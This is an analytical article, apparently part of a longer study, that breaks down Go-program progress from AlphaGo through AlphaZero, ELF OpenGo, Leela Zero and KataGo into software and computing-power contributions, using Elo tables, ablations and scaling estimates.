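DeepMind ran an internal tournament between AlphaGo and five other programs at five seconds a move. AlphaGo, on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games. To get closer games, DeepMind gave some opponents four handicap stones. White kept its komi in these games, so the handicap amounted to three free moves.

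| Program | Elo | Elo with four stones | KGS rank | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 3140 | | | |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 | | | |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 2526 | 6 dan | 77% |
| Zen | 1888 | 2413 | 6 dan | 86% |
| Pachi | 1298 | 1756 | 2 dan | 99% |
| Fuego | 1148 | | | |
| GNU Go | 431 | | 5 kyu | |

The single-machine AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, or about four amateur ranks at 230 points each. The handicap games are consistent with this, since AlphaGo gave its opponent three free moves and still won by a margin worth about one more rank. The ratings are only approximate, though. AlphaGo was rated 364 points above Crazy Stone with four handicap stones, which implies that it would win 89% of the games, but it won 77%. The same comparison for Zen gives a predicted 94% and an actual 86%. Each discrepancy is equivalent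 to about 150 rating points.

The link between the programs' ratings and human ratings depended on ten games against one player, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years running. AlphaGo, running on many machines, played him on 5–9 October 2015 and won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. It also won three of five faster informal games. DeepMind set Fan's rating at 2908, his published figure at the time, and added all ten games to the tournament results. Eight wins in ten games imply a lead of about 240 points, close to the difference between 2908 and AlphaGo's 3140.

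### Removing one part at a time

DeepMind then tested versions of AlphaGo with parts missing. Each version ran on the same single machine with five seconds per move. If a version lacked one of the networks, the other network also used the missing one's graphics processors. In versions without the policy network, the pattern-based substitute supplied the move probabilities throughout.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
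|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes (no search) | no | no | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the playouts by 713, and removing the value network by 474. The full version won at least 95% of its games against each of these reduced versions. By these ratings, the value network was the least important of the three parts, though it was also the most novel. Without playouts, AlphaGo was still about 250 points stronger than Crazy Stone, and without the value network it was almost 490 points stronger. The latter version is close to the network-guided search Maddison and colleagues tried in 2014.

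Without either network, AlphaGo was an ordinary tree-search program rated 1457 (bottom row of the table), about 470 points below Crazy Stone and not far above Pachi. Adding the networks raised its rating by 1,433 points, but that put it only 961 points above Crazy Stone, the best program previously available. The difference comes from hand-made knowledge in Crazy Stone that DeepMind had not reproduced and did not need.

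How much each network contributed also depends on the order in which they are added. Starting from playouts alone, the policy network adds 959 points and the value network then adds 474. In the opposite order, the value network adds 620 and the policy network then adds 813. Averaged over the two orders, the policy network adds 886 points and the value network 547. Both gains are large by the standards of earlier Go research, and neither is small enough beside the other to be called a refinement.

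DeepMind also tested smaller changes to the policy network and found that a more accurate network did not always make the search stronger. A wider network, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, won 67% of games against AlphaGo's own policy network when both chose moves without search. With search, it won only 55%, because it took 50% longer to evaluate each position. Averaging the wider network's answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy in predicting human moves to 57.0%, the best figure DeepMind reported, and its win rate without search to 69%. With search, that version won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds.

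Part of AlphaGo's strength still came from programmers who knew which facts about a Go position were worth computing. Its networks received the position as 48 layers of information, including how many liberties (adjacent empty points) each group had and whether a ladder (a long capturing sequence) would succeed. When the search used a policy network that saw only the stones, the program won 15% of its games against the version with the standard network, a loss of about 300 Elo points.

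### Lee Sedol, Ke Jie and the unpublished versions

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, four games to one in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016. Lee won the fourth game. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, all five games ended in resignation. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the fifth game was close until the very end. Lee resigned it after 280 moves.

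The program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 differed from the one that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind first described the changes in October 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which called the two versions AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks that were trained for longer, and it ran on 48 Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Its value network was trained on fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself, whereas AlphaGo Fan's was trained on games between policy networks without search. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, so each round of training started from stronger games.

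Some of the improvement came from tuning settings such as the constant c in the selection rule. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) reports that DeepMind at first tuned one setting at a time, which would have taken 8.3 days for six settings with five values each. The developers then switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to test. The paper reports that a round of tuning shortly before the Lee match raised the program's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 66.5%, a gain of about 120 Elo points without a new network or search method.

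The next version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 games out of 60 against leading professionals online in January 2017. That May it played three games in Wuzhen, China, against Ke Jie, whom Hassabis and Silver (2017) describe in *AlphaGo's next move* as the world number one. It won the first game by half a point and the other two by resignation. DeepMind trained its networks to predict who would win and gave no credit for winning by more, so the half-point margin does not show that the game was close. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that AlphaGo retired from competition after the third game.

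| Version | Games against people | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015, 5–0 | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016, 4–1 | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | professionals online, January 2017, 60–0; Ke Jie, May 2017, 3–0 | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | none | 5185 |

These ratings come from the 2017 paper and are based on games at five seconds a move. The first two versions ran on many machines and the last two on a single machine with four TPUs, so the differences in rating reflect hardware as well as software.

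Goodhill, in *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, gives Ke Jie's 2017 rating as about 3,700, close to AlphaGo Lee's. If the two scales are comparable, DeepMind's program drew level with the best human about five months after it beat Fan Hui. Higher ratings are less certain. Silver and colleagues included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high. They had no such check for Master or Zero, and Master's 60–0 score against people gives a minimum for its lead, but not its size. The 1,119-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and Master therefore depends on games between DeepMind's own programs.

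### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero removed most of the human knowledge used in AlphaGo. It started training from random weights and used no human games. Its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. A single network replaced AlphaGo's two, producing both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. AlphaGo Zero also ran no playouts, so its search evaluated new positions using only the network's estimate.

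Its main innovation was what the network learned from. AlphaGo's self-play in 2016 used only the result of each game, so every move in a won game became more probable, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero gave every position its own target. At each move the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations and recorded the share of them that went to each legal move. Training then pushed the network's probabilities towards those shares and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. In symbols, it reduced

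(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result, v the network's estimate of it, π the search's share for each move and p the network's probability for that move.

If the network gives a move a probability of 20% and the search, after looking ahead, uses 60% of its simulations on that move, training moves the 20% towards 60%. The next search starts from better probabilities and finds moves the last one missed. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself in each round. Every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind's system tested the latest network against the best one in 400 games and replaced the best one if the latest won more than 55%.

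The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months, after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games, and this version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Without search, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of the full AlphaGo Fan system, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the new version's rating by 2,130 points.

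DeepMind also trained the same network design on human games from KGS. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. Accuracy in predicting human moves was no longer a good guide to strength, though researchers had used it to compare Go networks since before 2014.

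### Separating the two network changes

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in two ways. DeepMind merged the policy and value networks, so that most of the layers served both purposes. It also used a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. To measure the effect of each change, DeepMind trained all four combinations (separate or merged, residual or plain) on the same 2 million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. It then played them against one another, all with AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds a move.

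The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about 600. Of DeepMind's published comparisons, this one separates causes best, because all four designs used the same data, search and time. But the residual network had 39 layers in its main part and the plain one had 12, so the first gain includes the effect of greater depth. The merged network needed one evaluation per position instead of two, and Silver and colleagues attribute part of the second gain to this. If doubling the speed adds about 100 points, as in the experiments that Grace collected, the extra speed explains only a small part of that gain. Silver and colleagues think the larger reason is that learning two tasks together kept the network from fitting either one too narrowly.

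Together the two changes account for about 1,200 points, roughly the distance from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that the simpler inputs, the merged network and the absence of playouts helped, but they give the main credit to the new training algorithm, which they say made the program much more powerful and efficient. The papers don't test the old training method with the new network, so the size of the algorithm's own contribution is unknown. All four test networks learned from games that the new algorithm had already produced, so the old design probably did better in the comparison than it would have with AlphaGo Lee's own training games.

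Comparing Master with Zero tests the value of human knowledge. Master had the same network design, training algorithm and search as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the playouts. Zero used none of these three and was 327 points stronger, which suggests that together they had stopped helping by 2017. In 2016, removing the playouts alone had made AlphaGo 713 points weaker. The difference is probably due to much better value estimates. This change means that each figure in the 2016 table applies only to the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested.

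### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, from December 2017, was AlphaGo Zero without the features specific to Go, so that the same program could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. It also updated one network continuously, without testing it against the previous best, and reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings without tuning them for each game.

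AlphaZero was only slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it won 60 of 100 games against the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported a 61% win rate at longer time limits. Either figure corresponds to a gain of 70 to 80 Elo points. The opponent was not the strongest AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero trained on batches of positions twice as large over the same number of steps. The result shows that the method could work without the Go-specific shortcuts if it had enough training. In the journal version, AlphaZero also beat Stockfish at chess, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games, a result no earlier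 Go method had come near.

### One large idea or several moderate ones

*AlphaGo is born*, a January 2016 post on a Princeton blog, called AlphaGo "truly a jump in performance" but also said that, at a high level, DeepMind had simply combined the existing tree search with deep learning. Both descriptions fit the component tests. Starting from Crazy Stone's Elo rating of 1929, the policy network added about 490 points and the value network 474. Running on many machines added another 250. The changes made before the Lee match added about 600, as did switching to residual networks and merging the policy and value networks. Most of these steps equal two or three amateur ranks, and none accounts for more than a fifth of the 3,256 points between Crazy Stone and the final AlphaGo Zero.

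These gains can still be credited to one large idea, which was to train deep networks to judge Go positions. Almost all of them came from a deep network or a better way to train one, and AlphaGo without its networks was weaker than existing commercial programs. Researchers outside Go had developed the basic technique, and on this view the separate gains followed when a well-equipped team spent two years working out how to apply it. The component tests cannot show whether one large idea or many separate gains is the better description, because they start from a program that already contains the idea. They do rule out a single discovery that carried Go programs from amateur level to beyond the best humans in one step.

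The choice matters for estimates of the returns to research because it affects whether the jump appears as one gain or several. An idea production function could in principle fit several gains of 500 points, each of which required its own time and experiments, as a period of fast growth. A single gain of 3,000 points would be much harder to fit.

The tests also leave out most of the research effort. DeepMind reported a few designs that failed, such as the value network trained on human games and the policy network that averaged over eight orientations. It did not report how many networks it trained or how many search variants it dropped. AlphaGo Zero's search settings came from a preliminary run, and the 40-day program's settings came from the three-day one, so unpublished runs preceded each published program. Research input includes the failures, so counting only the components in the final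 design would overstate the productivity of each unit of effort.

The published record also doesn't show exactly when the program improved. Outsiders saw AlphaGo's strength in October 2015, March 2016, January 2017 and October 2017, but DeepMind improved the program continually between those dates, routinely using the Bayesian tuning. Master was using the new network design nine months before the paper that explained it. A yearly series based on the publications would date that design's gain of 1,200 Elo points to October 2017, although DeepMind had finished much of the work by the end of 2016.

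## How much of the gain came from more computing power

While programmers improved their Go software, they also ran it on faster machines. Software efficiency, A, is the progress that remains after subtracting the effect of hardware, so any estimate of it depends on how many Elo points extra computing power adds. Some researchers measure this by fitting a line that relates the ratings of many programs from different years to the speed of their machines. Others run a single program on different amounts of hardware and compare its ratings.

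### A line through 104 observations

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted such a line for Go, along with others for chess, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected results of games between programs and people, relying heavily on Wedd's list, and asked developers for missing details. Little information survives about the computers behind the earliest programs, so the analysis starts in 1990. From 104 observations they estimated

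Elo = 1501 + 246 × log₁₀(computing power)

where computing power is in gigaflops, or billions of arithmetic operations per second. A program with ten times the computing power was 246 points stronger on average, with a standard error of 24. The computing power behind Go programs grew by 95% a year, close to a doubling. The programs' ratings rose by an average of 84 points a year, measured from the 1970s.

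These figures measure machine speed in operations per second, so they cover the computing used for playing and leave out training. Thompson and colleagues also compare AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and they credit AlphaGo with 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors and 48 TPUs. All of that hardware was for playing, but no single version of AlphaGo used it all. The first two numbers match the largest version in DeepMind's 2016 hardware tests, and the TPUs belong to the version that beat Lee Sedol. Leaving out training made little difference for most of the period, because the older programs did little or none, but it matters a great deal for AlphaGo and its successors.

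The ratings also mix two scales. For most programs, Thompson and colleagues inferred a rank from the opponent and the handicap, then converted it to points on the European Go Federation's scale, where an amateur rank is worth 100 points. But they give AlphaGo Zero 5135 points, which can only come from DeepMind's scale, where a rank is worth about 230. DeepMind's own figure is 5185, so 5135 is probably a copying error. The 50-point difference hardly matters, since the programs' ratings are typically about 400 points off the fitted line. The difference between the scales matters more, because it changes how much computing power a given Elo gap represents.

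Computing power explains 49% of the variation in the Go ratings and 88% in the chess ratings, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that it was at least as important as all other factors together in most of their cases. These percentages measure how closely the ratings follow the fitted line, not how much of the progress came from computing power. The other 51% in Go includes measurement error as well as software, and that error is large when a rank comes from one or two handicap games. The chess figure does not isolate the effect of hardware, because it measures computing power by the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends on how well the programmers wrote the code as well as on the chip.

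### What the line leaves for software

The slope gives a simple estimate of software progress, which the paper does not include. A doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so if computing power doubles every year, it adds 246 × 0.30, or about 74 points a year. Programs gained 84 points a year, which leaves 10 for software. Those 10 points equal the gain from 10/246, or 0.04, of a tenfold increase in computing power. Since 10^0.04 is about 1.10, software efficiency would have grown by only about 10% a year. The periods do not match exactly, because the 84 points are an average since the 1970s and the doubling dates from 1990.

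Ten percent is almost certainly too low for software's share of the gain, because a slope fitted across programs includes any software progress that came at the same time as the hardware. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 150 points to any program. Computing power doubles each year, or 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, which adds 45 points. Software efficiency grows by 58% a year, or 0.2 of a tenfold increase, which adds another 30. Ratings therefore rise by 75 points a year, and the fitted slope is 75/0.3, or 250 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The line fits perfectly, so the whole gain appears to come from computing power, although 40% of it came from software.

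In general, if s is the true gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, and the logarithms of A and of computing power, C, both grow steadily, the fitted slope is

s × (1 + growth of log A / growth of log C)

The regression cannot separate the two terms in the bracket. Real data are noisier than this, so some remainder is left, but the method pushes it towards zero.

The line fitted to playing strength against computing power overstates the contribution of computing power in Go before 2006. Programs with hand-written rules could not use extra processing power to find better moves, so more computing power added little to their strength. The fitted line implies that it added about 1,100 points between 1991 and 2006, but the best programs gained only seven or eight ranks, or 700 to 800 points on the European scale, mostly from better software.

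The chess estimates call for similar caution. Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, that computing power grew 38% a year, and that programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year. The same arithmetic leaves under 4 points a year for software, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 4% a year. Erdil and colleagues estimate Stockfish's gain at 55% a year since 2013. The periods differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that wide. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level years later, with far more computing power.

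Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. As a check, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the change from each observation to the next. The slope for Go fell to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 37, and computing power explained 24% of the variation. For chess, the slope fell from 242 to 93, and the share explained fell to 3%. This check removes a steady trend that both series share, but it cannot separate the effects of a new method and a bigger machine when a team introduces them together, as DeepMind did. With a slope of 209, the remaining gain in Go attributed to software rises from 10 points a year to 21, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 26% a year.

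Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes the improvement, based on experiments in each field, such as running the same weather model for longer, and on the large sums that owners spent on faster machines. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it does not show that the gain is 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. They acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

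### AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware

Running one program on different machines avoids this problem. The code and the trained networks stay the same, so any difference in strength must come from the hardware. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo in 2016, giving it two seconds per move. In the table, a search thread is one of the simulations the program runs in parallel.

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Search threads | Elo |
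|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2937 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3168 |

The second graphics processor added 557 points, the next two added 112, and the four after that added 40. With only one, the policy and value networks had to share it, and positions probably waited in a queue to be evaluated while the search continued. The smallest version that ran on many machines had eight times as many graphics processors as the largest single-machine version but was only 47 points stronger, perhaps because it ran just 12 threads. The 280-processor version won 53% of its games against the 176-processor one, with a margin of error from 39% to 67%, so the two may have been equally strong.

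The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in graphics processors depends on the starting point. Between 8 and 280 processors, AlphaGo gained 278 rating points, or about 180 per tenfold increase. Starting from two processors gives 200, and starting from one gives about 400. The regression slope of 246 falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The versions also played mostly against one another, which tends to exaggerate differences in rating. In direct play, the version with 176 processors won 77% of its games against the version with 8, which corresponds to a difference of 210 points, compared with 250 in their ratings.

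The number of threads mattered as much as the number of processors. On the same machine with 8 graphics processors, AlphaGo was rated 2203 with one thread and 2890 with 40. The 687-point gain came from using the same hardware more fully. A measure based on the machine's speed, like that of Thompson and colleagues, would show no change in computing power between the two versions.

### Brundage's hardware argument

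Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee Sedol, used these tests to argue that AlphaGo was a smaller advance in software than it seemed. In DeepMind's main comparison, AlphaGo was far stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, but it ran on 8 graphics processors and they had none. Brundage pointed out that with one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than they were. More hardware alone had raised the same program from amateur to professional level. He concluded that the gain on equal hardware was probably real, but much smaller than the gap between earlier programs on small clusters and AlphaGo on a very large one.

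AlphaGo with one graphics processor was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which corresponds to an 81% win rate, or a little over one amateur rank. It also had less time per move, because the hardware tests allowed two seconds and the tournament against other programs allowed five. On nearly equal hardware, then, AlphaGo gained about one rank, roughly what Go programs had gained in a typical year.

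But the comparison was unfavourable to AlphaGo, which DeepMind had designed for several graphics processors. Equal hardware is also hard to define here. Silver and colleagues gave each rival the best hardware it could use. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors and could not use graphics processors, so giving it eight would not have helped. AlphaGo's ability to use graphics processors to find better moves was part of its software's contribution. On the same 48 ordinary processors, without its networks but with more time per move, AlphaGo was rated only 1457. The networks and one graphics processor therefore added more than 700 points.

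Brundage wrote that AlphaGo's largest version used significantly more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. That is probably true, but MoGo had already run on a supercomputer in 2008 without reaching professional strength.

Brundage also plotted Elo against the number of graphics processors and extended the trend to about five minutes of thinking per move. This suggested that hardware and time alone might bring AlphaGo to around 3500, close to Lee Sedol's level. The slope at the top of the table gives a similar figure, if it holds that far. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, and at 180 points per tenfold increase that adds about 390 points to the largest version's 3168, for a total of about 3560. Nobody tested the projection, because DeepMind changed the program before the match, as Brundage had expected. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee at 3739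 with only five seconds a move.

He thought that if someone had first tried the same method 10 or 20 years later, it might have jumped from amateur to superhuman level in one step, because machines would have been much faster. If first tried 10 or 20 years earlier, it would probably have failed. On this view, the size of the jump depends partly on how much unused computing power had built up before a method could use it.

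### Computing power for training

The computing power a program uses in a match became a poor guide to its strength after 2016. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee, but its rating was 1,446 points higher. If the chips were equally fast, the regression line would predict a rating about 265 points lower.

On that line, a rating of 5135 requires about 6 × 10^14 gigaflops. That is more than 20 million times the power of ExxonMobil's supercomputer in 2019, according to the same paper. AlphaGo Zero lies far off the line because its strength came from better software and from the computation DeepMind had used to train it.

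Almost all of the computing for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 went into training. Silver and colleagues report that the program took about 0.4 seconds a move in its 29 million training games. At 150 moves a game, this is about 1.7 billion seconds, or 55 years of work for one machine with 4 TPUs, not counting the computing used to adjust the network's weights. In a match at five seconds a move, the same machine would work for about six minutes a game. Later programs needed far less training to reach the same strength.

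Later experiments on smaller games measured how training computation affects playing strength. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones (not the economist behind the Jones law) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and the first to connect their two sides wins. He varied the board size, the network's depth and width, and the length of training, then rated 2,800 snapshots of the programs in about 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set the zero of his rating scale at perfect play instead of at an arbitrary point.

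At every board size, the best programs played no better than random with very little training, and past a threshold they gained 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation until they reached perfect play. A program with twice the training computation of its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. Each extra row and column raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Strength rose smoothly, although Jones had wondered whether it would show spikes, which might have meant that a program had discovered some key insight.

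Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training computation let a program keep the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until it no longer searched at all. If Go followed the same rule, a program could make up for AlphaGo Zero's twelvefold cut in match hardware with about eight times as much training. At that rate, a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in training computation corresponds to about 425 points per tenfold increase during play, as long as adding computation to either still helps.

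*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found much the same for AlphaZero-style programs in Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to get several pieces in a row. It calculated training computation by multiplying the number of training steps, the simulations per move, the computation needed for one network evaluation, and the new positions generated for each step. The Elo rating of the best programs rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation until they played perfectly. The same method gave an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's data on small Hex boards. On the usual Elo scale, that is 520 points (1.3 × 400) for each tenfold increase in computation, close to Jones's own figure.

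These slopes are for a fixed training method, so they don't include gains from inventing a better one. They also come from games far smaller than Go, where programs reach perfect play and cannot improve further. No comparable experiment covers the full Go board at AlphaGo's scale, so the regression and DeepMind's 2016 tests are the main evidence for Go itself.

### Turning Elo gaps into computing power

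Software accounts for more of the same yearly gain when the effect of hardware is measured within a single program. In Grace's experiments, tree-search programs gained about 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power. Thompson and colleagues' 84 points a year are mostly on the European scale, where they equal 0.84 of a rank, or about 146 ordinary Elo points near 1 dan. If a yearly doubling of computing power supplied 100 of those points, software supplied the other 46, and its efficiency grew by about 38% a year instead of 10%. This probably still understates software's contribution, because it applies the gain per doubling from the tree-search years to the whole period, including years when faster machines helped much less.

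For hardware to have supplied half of the progress, as Grace estimated, computing power had to double about every 14 months. Thompson and colleagues' data imply that it doubled about every 12 or 13 months, so her estimate is plausible on this point.

The same conversion can express AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs as a multiple of computing power. On a single machine, AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. The table shows how much extra computing power would produce that gap under different slopes.

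| Source of the slope | Elo per tenfold | Computing power equal to 961 points |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 8 to 280 graphics processors | 180 | 220,000 times |
| Regression, as published | 246 | 8,000 times |
| Tree-search programs, 100 points per doubling | 332 | 780 times |
| AlphaGo, 1 to 280 graphics processors | 403 | 240 times |
| Regression, with European points converted at 230 per rank | 566 | 50 times |

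The estimates range from 50 to 220,000, so the conversion is nearly useless as a measurement. The slope is in an exponent, so a small change in it has a large effect on the result. Moving the regression slope by two standard errors in each direction gives estimates from 1,900 to 72,000. The rating gap is also uncertain, because the results of AlphaGo's handicap games against Crazy Stone differed from the ratings by about 150 points. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that changes the estimate fourfold.

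Part of the gap also came from AlphaGo's larger machine. If its 8 graphics processors made it 20 times as fast as Crazy Stone's, the software gain under the published slope would be 400-fold, not 8,000-fold.

The slope for tree-search programs is the most relevant one, because the question is how much more computing power Crazy Stone would have needed to match AlphaGo. It assumes that Crazy Stone would have kept gaining 100 points per doubling through almost ten more doublings. Grace's data already showed smaller gains at higher levels, so the estimate of 780 times as much computing power is more likely too low than too high. If Crazy Stone had stopped improving before it reached AlphaGo's rating of 2890, no amount of hardware would have been enough.

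Comparing the two programs at Crazy Stone's strength gives a very different result. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was still 252 points stronger than Crazy Stone, so it could have matched Crazy Stone with somewhat less hardware. That is not clearly less than the 32 ordinary processors Crazy Stone used, although a version of AlphaGo built for a small machine would probably have done better. The new software therefore brought little or no gain in A at strong amateur level, but a gain of perhaps several hundredfold at Fan Hui's level.

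## Cost of reaching the same strength after 2017

After 2017 several teams trained Go programs by AlphaGo Zero's method of self-play with search. When two of these programs reach the same strength, dividing the computation used to train the older one by the computation used to train the newer one gives software efficiency, A, without having to convert an Elo gap into computing power through an uncertain slope. This version of A covers training but not play, because by then nearly all the computation went into training.

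### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, measures how the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell over time on several tasks. In its main series, on image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For Go, the paper uses AlphaGo Zero's strength as the threshold. It estimates that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. AlphaZero therefore needed about 8 times less computation to reach the same strength (4.4 × 700,000/390,000). Over roughly a year, that means efficiency doubled every four months.

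The factor of 4.4 is the weak point of the estimate. DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, and Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe its total training compute as unknown. Hernandez and Brown also do not specify which version of AlphaGo Zero they mean. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the version trained for three days. AlphaZero trained for at least that long, so a total 4.4 times lower than AlphaGo Zero's fits the 40-day version better. If the compute figure comes from the longer run and the strength from the shorter one, the true reduction in compute is less than eightfold.

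The interval is uncertain too. DeepMind's first paper on AlphaZero appeared about two months after the one on AlphaGo Zero, and the journal version followed a year later. An eightfold gain over two months would be a doubling every three weeks. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go figure covers a short period and one research group, and they place it in a different regime from their image series. They also count only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

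Their measure starts only when some program has reached the threshold, so it leaves out the work that first made that strength possible. They suggest, for example, that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. Any series of this kind therefore leaves out the jump in strength from 2015 to 2017.

### The open replications

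DeepMind published neither the code nor the trained networks of these programs, so other teams rebuilt them. ELF OpenGo, from Facebook's AI laboratory, followed the published details of AlphaZero closely. Its self-play ran on 2,000 graphics processors, while AlphaZero's used 5,000 TPUs. The run lasted 16 days and produced about 20 million games, and the program reached superhuman strength after nine days.

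Tian and colleagues tested a prototype from April 2018 against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth. The prototype won all 20 games, five against each player. It ran on one graphics processor with 50 seconds a move, while its opponents had no time limit. The team had changed the code halfway through the prototype's training, so nobody can reproduce that run, but the final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

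The other main replication was Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto organised. Volunteers played its training games on their own computers, and it took more than a year to reach the top level. In 2018 the ELF prototype beat Leela Zero's network of the time by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF's, partly because they were twice as deep and partly because the project had trained on some games from ELF's networks. Counting only Leela Zero's own games therefore understates the computation that went into its strength.

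### KataGo

David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo as a personal project. In a Jane Street blog post, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, he explains that he had collected ideas he could test only in a self-play run, which needed enormous computing power. His paper of the same title (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo passed ELF's final network after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. KataGo used 1.4 processor-years against ELF's 74, or about one-fiftieth of the computation on the same type of chip.

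Wu also compared the runs by the number of network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size, which doesn't depend on how well each team used its machines. This again gave about a fiftyfold reduction. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of games against ELF in three 400-game matches, so the two programs were close enough in strength for a fair comparison. Wu also claims at least a tenfold reduction compared with Leela Zero, but that estimate is rougher because some of the project's data was no longer online.

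KataGo differed from AlphaZero in six main ways.

**Varied search effort.** A self-play game gives the value estimate one result to learn from, but gives the move probabilities a training target at every position. Learning to judge positions therefore needs many games, while learning to choose moves needs deep searches. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move as a compromise. After its first two days, KataGo ran up to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of the moves and 200 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. This averages 400 simulations a move, so the same computation produces 2.5 times as many games as full searches on every move would, but only about 62% as many fully searched positions.

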